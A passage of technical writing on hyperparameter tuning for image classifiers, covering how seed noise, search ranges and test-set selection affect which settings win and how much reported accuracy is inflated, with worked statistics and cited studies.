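The marginals had similar shapes on all ten datasets, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the important hyperparameters have much the same landscape everywhere. Huang and Li measured this similarity by comparing the scores of the same configurations on pairs of datasets. The median rank correlation across pairs was above 0.65, and the median overlap between each dataset's best 10% of configurations was about 40%.

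That figure is the number of configurations in both groups divided by the number in either, so it understates the agreement. With two groups of equal size, an overlap of 40% means that 57% of one dataset's best configurations are also among the other's best, compared with 10% by chance. A good configuration from another dataset is a sensible starting point, but more than 40% of the time it won't be in the top tenth on the new one. These medians come mostly from models for tabular data, and four of the six image tasks used small greyscale pictures in ten classes. NASBench-style networks also ranked quite differently on two tasks that don't involve ordinary photographs, recognising hand gestures from muscle signals and predicting fluid flow.

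Changing the amount of training can also move the best region. With a tenth of the training data, the median overlap with the full-data top 10% was above 60%, or three quarters of the configurations. The number of epochs had a large effect in NASBench-101, where full training took 108 epochs.

| Epochs | Rank correlation with full training | Share of the best 10% that stays in the best 10% |
|---|---|---|
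| 36 | 0.90 | 78% |
| 12 | 0.66 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 28% |

Short runs are useful for discarding poor networks but unreliable for ranking good ones. Seed noise, which is larger in short runs, causes part of the disagreement between short-run and long-run rankings.

The importance rankings carry over less well when the datasets differ a lot in size or content. *Design Choices That Matter* (Gholami Shiri, Tuba and colleagues, 2026) applied functional ANOVA to published results on satellite and aerial images, where each image can have several labels. Its first analysis covered 48 models on seven datasets. On the three largest, with more than 100,000 images each, the choice between fine-tuning all the weights and retraining only the last layer explained most of the variance. On a set of 216 images, the architecture mattered more, and the older VGG networks beat deeper ResNets. Size doesn't fully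 explain this, because two datasets with about 3,000 images each fell into different groups. The grouping is only suggestive with so few models and datasets, but it is a good reason to recompute importance for a new kind of image.

### What a unique best setting can mean

An accuracy surface almost always has a single highest point, because two configurations are unlikely to have exactly equal means, but nearby settings can be nearly as good. Suppose doubling or halving the best learning rate lowers accuracy by 1 point and the curve is a parabola on a log scale. Then any rate within a factor of 1.6 of the best loses less than 0.5 points, and any rate within a factor of 1.25 loses at most about 0.1. If the best learning rate is 0.1, every rate from 0.08 to 0.125 is therefore within about a tenth of a point of the best accuracy.

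In the shared search over seven hyperparameters, with γ = 2, the optimum was narrow in about two directions, and moving in the others could make little difference. Those other directions may be combinations of settings, such as the one along the ridge, so changing any single setting alone could still matter.

The number of directions that matter also depends on the tolerance. If a hyperparameter changes accuracy by 0.05 points between the middle and the edge of its range, it does not affect a γ fitted at a tolerance of 0.5 points, but at 0.01 points it adds another direction with its own best value. Measurements of γ describe the surface at scales somewhat larger than the seed noise, so they cannot rule out smaller effects.

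The search range also limits what a search can show, because when the best value found is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie beyond it. Categorical choices, such as the optimiser, divide the performance surface into separate pieces, each with its own peak.

The number of good configurations doesn't show whether they form one plateau or several. A check that needs only one more run is to train a configuration halfway between two good ones that are far apart, using a log scale for learning rate and weight decay. If all three score about the same, they probably belong to one plateau. If the middle one is worse by several σ, either the plateau is curved or there are two separate peaks, and averaging the settings of several good runs would be a mistake.

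## Whether the best settings change from one seed to the next

A learning rate of 0.05 may give the best accuracy in a sweep with one seed, and 0.1 in the same sweep with another. The two rates may be almost equally good, and chance decides which comes first. Some seeds may also give higher accuracy than others at every learning rate. Or each seed may have its own best learning rate, in which case 0.05 would come first again if the sweep were repeated with the first seed. Only this last possibility, an interaction between seed and setting, would justify retuning for every new seed.

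The equation Y = g(x) + E puts all of this into E. Splitting E into three parts keeps the possibilities apart:

Y = g(x) + A(s) + B(s, x) + R

As before, g(x) is the mean accuracy of configuration x over all seeds. A(s) is the amount by which seed s raises or lowers accuracy at every configuration, and B(s, x) is the additional effect specific to seed s with configuration x. R is the change in accuracy when someone repeats a run with the same seed and configuration but a negligible alteration, such as a different last decimal place in one initial weight. R is not small, because training amplifies such alterations.

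A seed effect A(s) cannot change which setting ranks first in a sweep that uses one seed throughout, because it adds the same amount to every setting's result. It affects the ranking only when the settings get different seeds, as they do in most random searches, and then it acts as extra noise.

Interaction and noise are easy to confuse on hardware that repeats every calculation exactly. If a tuner finds the best learning rate for seed 1, reruns it and gets the identical score, that shows only that the computer is deterministic, not that seed 1 has its own optimum. If a change in the tenth decimal place of one weight would have made another learning rate win, the preference is part of the noise, R, and could disappear with the next software update.

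### An experiment that separates the explanations

The experiment needs a grid of k settings by m seeds, with every combination trained r times. Each repeat keeps the seed and changes one initial weight by the smallest possible step. Three quantities come out of the scores:

1. M_R is the variance among the r repeats of one combination, averaged over all combinations. It estimates σ_R².
2. M_B measures how far the combinations depart from a simple sum of a seed effect and a setting effect. For each combination, take its mean, subtract the seed's mean and the setting's mean, and add the overall mean. Then square the results, add them up, multiply by r and divide by (m − 1)(k − 1). On average this gives σ_R² + rσ_B².
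3. M_A is rk times the variance among the m seed means. On average it gives σ_R² + rσ_B² + rkσ_A².

The sizes of the interaction and the seed effect follow by subtraction:

σ_B² ≈ (M_B − M_R)/r

σ_A² ≈ (M_A − M_B)/(rk)

Separating an interaction from noise requires repeats, because with one run per cell (r = 1) there is no M_R to subtract. A plain grid of settings by seeds can still show a seed effect.

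*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn by trial and error to navigate small maps, uses a design of this kind. It separates differences between training seeds, differences between maps, the tendency of particular seeds to do better on particular maps, and the noise from re-evaluating the same network. For tuning, hyperparameter settings replace the maps, and every repeat has to be a new training run, which requires much more compute.

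Picard's scan of CIFAR-10 seeds had one run per seed at a single setting, so each score combines A, B and R. Because the spread of scores across 500 seeds stopped narrowing after about epoch 25, Picard inferred that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. But pure noise would produce the same pattern, since 500 runs that each end up somewhere different also have a stable spread. The scan shows that the 500 trained networks had different scores, but not that a high-scoring seed would score high again after a negligible change or at a different learning rate. Picard could have tested part of this by running the same seeds through his short and long recipes and correlating the two sets of scores.

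### How often noise alone changes the winner

Suppose accuracy falls by 1 point when the learning rate is ten times too large or too small, and the drop is quadratic in the logarithm of the rate. A rate that is off by a factor of f then lowers accuracy by (log₁₀ f)² points. For a factor of 2, the drop is 0.09 points, which is less than the run-to-run noise of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet (σ = 0.12).

If two settings differ by d in mean accuracy and each gets n runs, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The worse setting comes out ahead with probability

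Φ( −d / (σ√(2/n)) )

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. The table gives this probability for σ = 0.12.

| True gap (points) | Learning rate wrong by a factor of | 1 run each | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 45% | 42% | 40% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 38% | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 28% | 15% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 12% | 2% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

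A real sweep has more than two settings, so the winner changes more often. If a sweep tries the rates 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 once each, and the true optimum is 0.1, then 0.1 wins only 56% of the time. Nearly all the other wins go to 0.05 or 0.2. Two such sweeps with different seeds pick the same winner about 41% of the time. Picking the wrong rate loses only 0.04 points on average. The winner should therefore be expected to vary between seeds when the grid is fine compared with the width of the peak.

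The winning settings scatter even more along a ridge. A loss increase of ½hu² stays below the noise out to a distance u proportional to 1/√h, so if the surface is 25 times less curved along the ridge than across it, the winners spread about five times as far in that direction. The best learning rate may then vary widely between searches while the product ηλ hardly changes, so it makes sense to compare winners by that product before concluding that the best settings differ between searches.

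Proving that one setting is better takes far more runs than guessing correctly which one is. *Memory or a Clock?* gives the usual formula for the number of seeds:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V/d²

V is the variance of the difference between two settings for one seed, and the constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With σ = 0.12 and independent runs, V is 0.0288, so detecting a gap of 0.1 points takes 23 seeds per setting. With five seeds per setting, the better one would have the higher average 91% of the time for a gap of that size.

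Three seeds are too few to learn much about small gaps, as Li and colleagues found with their transformer, which processes an image in successive crops. They trained three variants with the same three seeds on ImageNet-R and compared them seed by seed. One variant averaged 0.100 points more than another, with a 95% interval from −0.622 to +0.822. For a different pair, the difference was −0.033 points, with an interval from −1.786 to +1.719.

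Li and colleagues' figures also show how unreliable seed matching is with so few runs. If the variants had responded to the seeds independently, the seed-by-seed differences would have had standard deviations of about 0.40 and 0.53 points for the two pairs. The intervals imply 0.29 and 0.71 instead, so matching seeds seemed to help in one comparison and hurt in the other, probably by chance.

### Forty sweeps of one network

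No published study appears to run the full experiment on an image classifier and report the interaction between seed and settings. The closest data come from *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021), for which Cooper, Lu and colleagues collected them for a different purpose. They trained a VGG-16, an older 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs with Adam. The grid had six learning rates, five seeds and eight small values of ε, the constant that prevents division by zero. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) reprints the test accuracy of every run.

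At Adam's usual value, ε = 10⁻⁸, the accuracies were as follows.

| Learning rate | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 78.27% | 78.10% | 77.89% | 78.55% | 77.94% | 78.15% |
| 0.0001 | 83.51% | 83.75% | 83.89% | 83.80% | 84.03% | 83.80% |
| 0.0003 | 89.85% | 89.46% | 89.78% | 89.50% | 89.83% | 89.68% |
| 0.0005 | 90.24% | 90.33% | 90.34% | 90.37% | 90.33% | 90.32% |
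| 0.001 | 90.01% | 89.91% | 90.27% | 89.55% | 89.73% | 89.89% |
| 0.005 | 78.21% | 78.19% | 75.73% | 78.37% | 78.14% | 77.73% |

A learning rate of 0.0005 was best for all five seeds. If each combination of seed and ε counts as one sweep, it was best in 39 of 40 sweeps. The exception was seed 1 at ε = 10⁻⁴, where 0.001 scored 90.71% and 0.0005 scored 90.23%.

That exception came from the one value of ε where the top of the curve was flat, with the five-seed averages for 0.0005 and 0.001 only 0.06 points apart. At the other seven values of ε, 0.0005 beat the next-best setting by 0.39 to 0.85 points and was the best setting for every seed. This is the pattern we would expect from noise, with the best setting changing only when the leading settings are nearly tied.

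The same scores allow a rough version of the full experiment. Adam adds ε to a quantity that is usually far larger, so changing ε from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹¹ should hardly alter any single step. For each learning rate and seed, the five runs with ε in that range can therefore stand in for five repeats of the same seed under a tiny perturbation, although Cooper and colleagues did not intend this use. The three best learning rates and five seeds give 75 runs. The formulas above give these estimates.

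| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) | Could noise alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of one seed at one setting (R) | 0.16 | – |
| Seed effect shared by all three learning rates (A) | 0.09 | Hardly: under 1 time in 1,000 |
| Interaction of seed and learning rate (B) | 0.05 | Easily: about 1 time in 6 |

The seed has a small effect. Seed 2 averaged 89.80% over its 15 runs and seed 3 averaged 90.05%. There is no clear sign of an interaction between seed and settings, though results from five seeds are consistent with one that has a standard deviation of up to about 0.15 points.

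Fitting a parabola, on a log scale, to each seed's averages at the three learning rates gives an estimate of that seed's best rate. The five estimates lie between 0.00057 and 0.00061. They vary by about 3%, which is as much as noise in the averages would produce by itself. Retuning this network for every seed would change the learning rate by a few per cent and gain far less than 0.01 points.

These data cover one network, one optimiser and one hyperparameter, with everything else fixed. An interaction between seed and learning rate may be more likely near the point where training diverges, since a seed that starts in a sharply curved region might fail at a rate that works for other seeds. At 0.005, the highest rate on the grid, the five seeds ranged from 75.73% to 78.37% at ε = 10⁻⁸ and from 67.94% to 75.23% at ε = 10⁻⁴. The additive model with constant noise does not hold at that rate,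 but the network also trains so poorly there that no tuner would choose it.

The seed effect matters in practice when deciding whether to reuse the same seeds for every setting. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend reusing them, because any effect the runs share cancels out of the comparison. In the 75 runs, the results of two settings trained with the same seed had a correlation of about 0.2, so reusing seeds would cut the variance of a comparison by about a fifth. This gain is modest but requires no extra runs.

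### Whether some seeds are better than others

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argued that people who train language models should tune the seed as they tune the learning rate or regularisation strength, especially for pretrained transformers, which are very sensitive to it. He reviewed 85 language processing publications and found that more than half used seeds in ways he considered risky, such as fixing one seed for replicability.

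Tuning an image classifier's seed is useful only if a good seed stays good on new test images, which it mostly doesn't. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Jordan in which a seed's accuracy on one half of the test images said almost nothing about its accuracy on the other half (the correlation was 3.1%). This agrees with Jordan's estimate that little of the spread between seeds would remain with unlimited test images. The seed effect of 0.09 points in the VGG-16 data comes from a single test set, so it probably also consists largely of borderline images that a given seed tends to get right.

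The same 2026 study found much higher correlations for its own measure, the share of images with a provably stable answer. They were 96.3% on one dataset and 45.5% on another. A seed that scores well on that measure can really be better, but the correlations differ too much between the two datasets to assume this for a new one.

Image generators also behave differently. *The FID Lottery* (2026) scores them by FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. When 24 training runs used identical seeds and differed only in rounding, their final weight vectors differed by 5 to 6% of their length. Yet the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047, against 0.438 across different seeds. In those networks, nearly all the variation in FID came from the seed and hardly any from rounding.

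Summers and Dinneen found almost the opposite for a classifier, where changing one weight by the smallest possible amount caused most of the variation that changing the seed did. One likely reason is that accuracy depends on whether each image is classified correctly, and a small change in the weights can change the predictions for many borderline images, while FID averages over 50,000 generated images.

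When seeds differ in quality, their ranking still depends on the settings. *The FID Lottery* ranks 25 trained image generators twice, once without guidance and once with the best guidance strength for each seed. Guidance is a setting, applied when the finished network generates images, that makes them match their class more strongly. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.73, and 8 of the 25 seeds moved by at least five places. Training length also mattered. Until about halfway through training, a seed's rank was a poor guide to its rank after 2 million steps, so a seed picked in short runs could turn out mediocre in long ones.

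### Repeated searches on CIFAR-10

Some studies repeat an entire search, which is closer to how people tune models than testing each setting with each seed. Several things can change between repeated searches, so the results are weaker evidence about the effect of seeds.

Fregonara and colleagues (2026) ran 240 searches on CIFAR-10, 30 for each of eight convolutional networks. Each search drew 30 random configurations from these ranges:

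| Hyperparameter | Range searched | Where the winners lay |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.5, log scale | Most common values well inside the range |
| Weight decay | 0.00001 to 0.01, log scale | Most common values well inside the range |
| Momentum | 0.8 to 0.99 | Most common values well inside the range |
| Training steps | 75,000 to 141,000, log scale | Clustered at the upper limit |
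| Initialisation seed | Any integer up to about 2 billion | – |

The best learning rates, weight decays and momentum values varied from search to search, but they did not cluster at the edges of the search ranges, so they mostly fell in the same region. Longer training was clearly better, and the best number of steps is probably above the search limit.

Every search drew new training, validation and test images, new candidate configurations and new seeds, so any of these could change which configuration won, not just the seed. Two searches almost never had a configuration in common, so their winners were almost bound to differ.

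One comparison changes little besides the images used for scoring. In each search, Fregonara and colleagues scored the same 30 trained networks on a validation set and a test set, each with about 11,000 images, and picked the most accurate network on each. In 116 of the 240 searches (48.3%), the two winners had equal test accuracy, and in 98.3% of those cases they were the same configuration. If the scores had been pure noise, the two sets would have agreed on a winner about one time in 30. The differences between configurations were therefore real, but in just over half the searches they were too small to produce the same winner on both sets.

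In the searches where the two winners differed, the one chosen on the test images scored about 0.23 points higher on those images, on average. That lead did not carry over when Fregonara and colleagues scored the winners on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected images of the same kind. Averaged over all 240 searches, the winners chosen on validation images reached 86.16% and those chosen on test images 86.12%. So changing the images often changed which settings won but not how well the winner performed, as one would expect on a plateau.

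The ranking of networks was also unstable. Fregonara and colleagues ranked the eight networks by their tuned accuracy in each round of searches. Between any two rounds, the order of 2.48 of the 28 pairs of networks differed on average. Independent normal noise with the reported means and standard deviations would reverse about 2.4 pairs, which is enough to explain the result. Most of the reversals should involve ResNet-56, ResNet-44 and VGG-15, whose average accuracies are within 0.16 points of one another.

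Bouthillier and colleagues kept the training seeds fixed in their repeated searches, so only the settings tried changed. On CIFAR-10 they tuned four hyperparameters of a VGG-11: the learning rate (0.001 to 0.3), weight decay (0.000001 to 0.01), momentum (0.5 to 0.99) and the speed at which the learning rate decays. They ran the 20 searches of up to 200 trials with each of three methods. These were random search, Bayesian optimisation (which uses earlier results to choose the next setting) and a grid whose end points they shifted at random by up to half a step. The shifts were meant to imitate the arbitrary choices people make when they set up a grid.

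The results varied about as much as they did with new initial weights. In most cases the variation stopped shrinking before the 50th trial, so longer searches would not have made the results more repeatable. Fixing the seed did not remove R, which is new for every setting tried. Bouthillier and colleagues report how much the scores varied but not which settings won, so the experiment cannot show whether the 20 winning settings lay on one plateau.

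Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026) measured how many good settings a noisy ranking misses. In *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps with thousands of randomly shaped learning-rate schedules, using ten seeds per schedule and trying 16 peak learning rates for each shape. They then retrained the best 100 with all combinations of ten initialisations and ten data orders. Ranking with one seed missed 41% of the schedules that belonged in the top 100. Ranking with ten seeds missed 25%, against a noise floor of 17%. They ranked schedules by training loss, so the miss rates may differ for a ranking by accuracy.

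Naganuma and colleagues also ran their search on linear regression, where they could compute the best possible schedule. The schedules that won the search seemed to beat it, but when retrained with 1,000 seeds, they did slightly worse. Someone who looked only at the search would have been wrong about the shape of the best schedule.

### When the search range changes the winner

Cooper and colleagues found that the choice of search range can change the outcome of a comparison. They repeated an experiment by Wilson and colleagues comparing optimisers on VGG-16. When they used a grid over the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, plain SGD and SGD with momentum reached higher test accuracy than Adam. When they also searched over Adam's ε, up to very large values, all three optimisers performed about equally well.

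They expected this result before running any experiments. Adam divides each step by √s + ε. When ε is much larger than √s, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam becomes SGD with momentum at a learning rate of η/ε. A search that includes large values of ε, with learning rates to match, therefore includes SGD with momentum, so Adam should do at least as well.

Cooper and colleagues trained every setting five times, and the first comparison looked statistically convincing. Its error bars showed the variation between seeds within one grid, but the conclusion changed because the grid changed, so more seeds would not have exposed the problem.

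In an experiment on text, a smaller change to the grid was enough to reverse which optimiser did better. They tuned the learning rate of a recurrent language model for two versions of momentum SGD, Nesterov and heavy ball, with ten runs for each combination of optimiser and grid. Nesterov did better with a grid of 1, 5, 10 and so on up to 40, while heavy ball did better with a grid of 10, 20, 30 and 40.

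Cooper and colleagues propose splitting one large random search into several smaller ones and accepting a conclusion only if every part supports it. They prove that, within a fixed computing budget, this prevents a tuner from reaching contradictory conclusions, though the conclusion it reaches can still be wrong. The same split can show how stable a winning setting is, without extra trials. If 200 random trials are split into four groups of 50 and the four winners have similar values of ηλ, the region they share does not depend on a few lucky runs. If the winners are far apart but score about the same when retrained, they probably lie on a plateau or a ridge.

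## Choosing a setting and reporting its accuracy

Two careful searches for the same classifier can end at different settings, and each winning score is partly due to luck. A tuner can still report accuracy honestly by choosing the setting with some runs and measuring it with others. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the range of each hyperparameter and the number of trials (configurations to train) before starting.
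2. Run the search, with one run per configuration.
3. Retrain the best few configurations with new seeds and compare their means.
4. If several settings are about equally good, take one from the interior of the plateau.
5. Train the chosen configuration with another set of seeds, score those runs once on images that played no part in the choice, and report the mean, the standard deviation, the number of runs and the size of the search.

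*The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks trained on streams of data, follows a strict version of this. The experimenters made every choice on seeds 0 to 4, using the same fixed rule for the new method and the ordinary networks. They took the setting with the highest mean among those with no failed run. They then kept those settings and ran each comparison once, on five seeds that no tuning run had used.

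### The range and the number of trials

Writing down the number of trials in advance stops a tuner from searching until a lucky run appears, and it gives competing methods the same chance. Lourie and colleagues recommend the usual log scale for the learning rate and a logit scale for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit. The logit scale stretches the region near each limit, so 0.99 and 0.999 are about as far apart as 0.9 and 0.99. Narrow ranges make the search faster but must still contain the optimum.

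A tuner should look for trials that diverge, as well as for best settings at the edge of the range. If a large share of trials diverge, the range is too wide or the code has a bug. According to Google, if the best trials have learning rates just below the point where training fails, instability is probably keeping the network from using higher rates.

It is harder to tell whether the trials are dense enough. Google suggests running as many as the budget allows and checking how many fall in the good region. For this stage it prefers quasi-random search, which spreads trials more evenly than independent random draws, and it saves Bayesian optimisation for the last search.

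### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots the best score found against the number of trials, which shows whether more searching would help. With random search, one set of trials is enough to estimate the whole curve. If F(y) is the probability that a single trial scores at most y, the best of k trials scores at most y with probability F(y)ᵏ. The median tuning curve at k is the y for which F(y)ᵏ equals one half, so 48 trials can also be used to estimate the typical best score from a search of 5 or 20.

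The estimate can be badly wrong. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two kinds of text classifier using 25 trials each. The recurrent network overtook the simpler classifier after 13 trials according to one standard estimator, and after 20 according to another. With a different sample of 25 trials, it never overtook the simpler one.

They therefore put confidence bands around the curve. These bands assume nothing about the shape of the accuracy surface, but they need many trials. At 80% confidence, they take about 6.25 trials per step, so 48 trials cover only the first eight steps. The noisy quadratic that Lourie and colleagues introduced in 2025 assumes a shape, which lets its bands extend beyond all 48 trials.

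Comparisons between two methods should use equal total compute, which is the number of trials times the average compute per trial. Lourie and colleagues (2023) offer a rule of thumb for comparing tuning curves. Evidence of a difference is strong if the confidence bands do not overlap over a substantial part of the curve, and fair if each band excludes the other method's estimate. The curves also depend on the search range, so a method will look easy to tune if its range closely surrounds settings already known to work.

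### How much the winner's score overstates its accuracy

If 30 equally good configurations each get one run, the best score will on average be 2.04σ above their common mean, or 0.25 points at σ = 0.12. Someone who compared that score with a typical run of an equally good baseline would report a false gain of that size.

Most searches also include worse configurations, which are seldom selected, so the bias is usually smaller. The next table uses the invented surface again, with γ = 2, 20% of configurations within one point of the best, and σ = 0.12. Accuracies are in points relative to the best possible mean.

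| Trials | Winner's score in a typical search | Average true mean of a winner with that score | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.34 | −0.34 | under 0.01 |
| 30 | −0.10 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| 100 | +0.03 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | +0.18 | −0.05 | 0.23 |

Noise rarely determines which configuration scores highest when there are few trials, because the top configurations differ enough in accuracy, but with many trials it often decides among configurations that are nearly equal. Going from 100 to 1,000 trials raises the best validation score by 0.15 points but the selected configuration's true accuracy by only 0.03. A tuning curve built from validation scores can therefore keep climbing after true accuracy has almost stopped improving.

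Keeping the best saved copy from each run adds to the bias. *GeNeX* (2026), a paper on overfitting to validation images, counts the number of models times the number of saved copies as the number of looks at the validation set. Thirty equally good runs with ten copies each would give 300 looks. If all 300 scores were independent, the best would be 2.9σ too high. Copies from one run resemble each other, so the actual bias is between 2.0σ and 2.9σ. Using the accuracy after the last epoch avoids this added bias.

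### Retraining the leaders

Retraining the search's best configurations with new seeds removes the effect of lucky seeds from their scores. Five configurations with five new seeds each take 25 runs, and if the standard deviation between seeds is σ = 0.12 points, each mean has a standard error of 0.05 points. The mean should exclude the original run, because the search selected it for its high score. Most configurations will score slightly lower than they did in the search. If one falls by many times σ, the likely causes are occasional failed runs or a difference between the search and retraining code.

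*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) studies networks that trade ordinary accuracy against the share of images with a provably stable answer. The search scored each configuration once and kept those that no other configuration beat on both measures. When the experimenters retrained the selected configurations with three seeds, some were worse than others in the group on both measures. They considered averaging several runs during the search itself, but that would have taken too much compute. Repeating runs only for the selected configurations takes far less.

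Choosing the setting with the highest mean after retraining reintroduces a small upward bias. If five settings are equally good and each is run five times, the highest mean is about 0.06 points too high on average at σ = 0.12. The last step therefore uses another set of seeds.

### Choosing inside the plateau

After retraining, several configurations often have accuracies too close to rank. It then makes sense to prefer one whose neighbouring settings also do well, because small changes in data, software or training length can move the optimum. If two learning rates tie, the lower one is safer, because accuracy falls much faster above the best rate than below it.

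A few clean runs are weak evidence that a setting is stable, because a rare divergence usually won't show up in so few. Failures at slightly higher learning rates are a better warning, as are two extra runs, one at 1.25 times the chosen rate and one at the rate divided by 1.25. If accuracy drops by several σ in one of them, the setting is at the edge of the range that works well.

The search has already scored the neighbouring settings, and a smooth curve fitted to all the scores gives a steadier estimate of the peak than the highest single score. Bayesian optimisation fits such a curve anyway. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 study of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on 118 datasets. In that study, choosing the final setting by the fitted curve's prediction improved accuracy on new data.

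### What happens when the test images also choose the setting

Retraining with new seeds doesn't correct for a setting that happens to suit the validation images, so the final score should come from images not used in the search. The table shows how much choosing settings on the test images raises the reported accuracy in CIFAR-10 searches by Fregonara and colleagues. For each network, it gives the average test accuracy of the winners chosen on validation images and of those chosen on test images, over 30 searches of 30 trials.

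| Network | Chosen on validation images | Chosen on test images | Inflation (points) | SD across searches (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake | 95.36% | 95.47% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | 94.68% | 94.79% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.43% | 94.51% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-56 | 93.74% | 93.81% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.61% | 93.73% | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| VGG-15 | 93.58% | 93.71% | 0.13 | 0.26 |
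| ResNet-32 | 93.10% | 93.25% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-20 | 92.34% | 92.52% | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The inflation in reported accuracy is about half the standard deviation across searches. It would be somewhat larger relative to seed noise alone, because each search also drew new training and test images, which increases the standard deviation. Averaging more searches does not remove the inflation, because it is always upward.

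The eight networks kept the same order when all of them were tuned on the test images. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparing test-tuned results with each other is reasonable, but comparing them with validation-tuned results is unfair. For example, VGG-15 overtook ResNet-44 when only VGG-15 was tuned on the test images, and ResNet-44 came within 0.01 points of overtaking ResNet-56 when only ResNet-44 was.

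The unchanged order is only weak evidence that rankings would hold among networks with similar accuracy. Neighbours in the table are 0.43 points apart on average, several times the inflation, and the experimenters say that the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart to swap places easily. They also tested only random search, which doesn't use earlier scores to pick the next trial. A method or a person that learns from each test score could exploit the test images more.

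The size of the test set matters more than any of these factors. When Fregonara and colleagues chose settings directly on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1, this inflated accuracy there by about 0.4 points, versus an average of 0.12 on test sets of about 11,000 images. The binomial error is 0.77 points on the small set and 0.23 on the larger ones, so the inflation grew by roughly the same factor as the error. On MNIST-1D, a set of short synthetic signals with about 736 test examples, the inflation reached 1.56 points.

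### When tuning picks a worse classifier

An inflated score need not mean a bad choice, since the winner may still be the best configuration tried. Schneider and colleagues use the word overtuning for the case in which the search had already found a better configuration and then abandoned it. They compare the final winner with every configuration that led the search at some point:

relative overtuning = (best true accuracy among all leaders − true accuracy of the final winner) / (best true accuracy among all leaders − true accuracy of the first configuration)

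If the first configuration has a true accuracy of 94.0%, a later leader 94.8% and the final winner 94.6%, relative overtuning is the 0.2 points lost divided by the 0.8 points gained, or 0.25. A value above 1 means that the final configuration is less accurate than the first. About 70% of the searches in the reanalysis had a value below 0.1, and 10% had a value above 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches that improved on the first configuration by less than 0.1 points, because the ratio is unstable when the improvement is that small.

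Overtuning varied widely between collections. Two collections had overtuning in more than half of their searches, while PD1, which includes image classifiers, had very little. Dataset size explains part of this variation. In one collection of small two-class problems, going from 500 to 5,000 examples roughly halved the odds of any overtuning. Longer searches raised the odds, but the increase levelled off towards the end. Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts.

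*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reports milder overfitting. Over searches of 200 trials, the gaps to the best possible validation and test scores shrank together, and no search method overfitted enough to need early stopping. Someone tuning on tens of thousands of validation images can therefore worry mainly about the reported accuracy, while someone with a few hundred should also worry about the choice of setting.

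Averaging results over several splits into training and validation data helps in that case. Ranking configurations by loss can also help. Loss varies less than accuracy because it uses the probability the model gives to each image's label, not just whether the prediction is right. Schneider and colleagues found less severe overtuning with loss, though the setting with the lowest loss may not have the highest accuracy. Reserving extra images for the final choice can lead to a worse setting, because it leaves fewer images for the search.

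### How many runs a comparison needs

For two methods with independent runs, the sample-size formula given earlier becomes

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/d²

runs per method, for the same 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points.

| σ (points) | d = 0.05 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (ResNet-18, ImageNet) | 91 | 23 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.15 (ResNet-9, CIFAR-10) | 142 | 36 | 9 | 4 |
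| 0.25 (a noisier recipe) | 392 | 98 | 25 | 11 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The smallest entries are too low because the formula treats σ as known. If σ has to be estimated from the same three runs, the chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference falls to about 60%, and each method needs four runs. Using the same seeds for the methods reduces the number of runs needed slightly, from 23 to 19 at the correlation of 0.2 seen in the VGG-16 data.

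*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired difference, and deciding on the smallest gain worth having. An estimate from ten seeds is still quite uncertain, and the formula for the number of runs squares it, so if the pilot gives 23 runs, the number actually needed could be anywhere from 11 to about 75.

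The choice of test also sets a minimum number of seeds. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a small network that identifies crop diseases in photographs and beat six pretrained networks on all five seeds, by 0.33 to 0.61 points on average. None of these differences was significant under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the order and signs of the differences. With five pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, however large the lead. With six pairs, the smallest is 0.031, so a lead on every seed would have been significant at the 0.05 level.

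A test that finds no significant difference does not show that two settings are equally good. An equivalence test, which Knopov and Shvai apply to training runs, requires the confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within a stated margin. With a margin of 0.1 points and σ = 0.12, two truly equal settings need about 25 runs each to pass 80% of the time. Readers can try such plans on existing data. Knopov and Shvai used a public collection of one small CIFAR-10 network trained with 1,000 seeds, and a companion collection has 128 configurations with ten seeds each.

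### Varying every source of randomness

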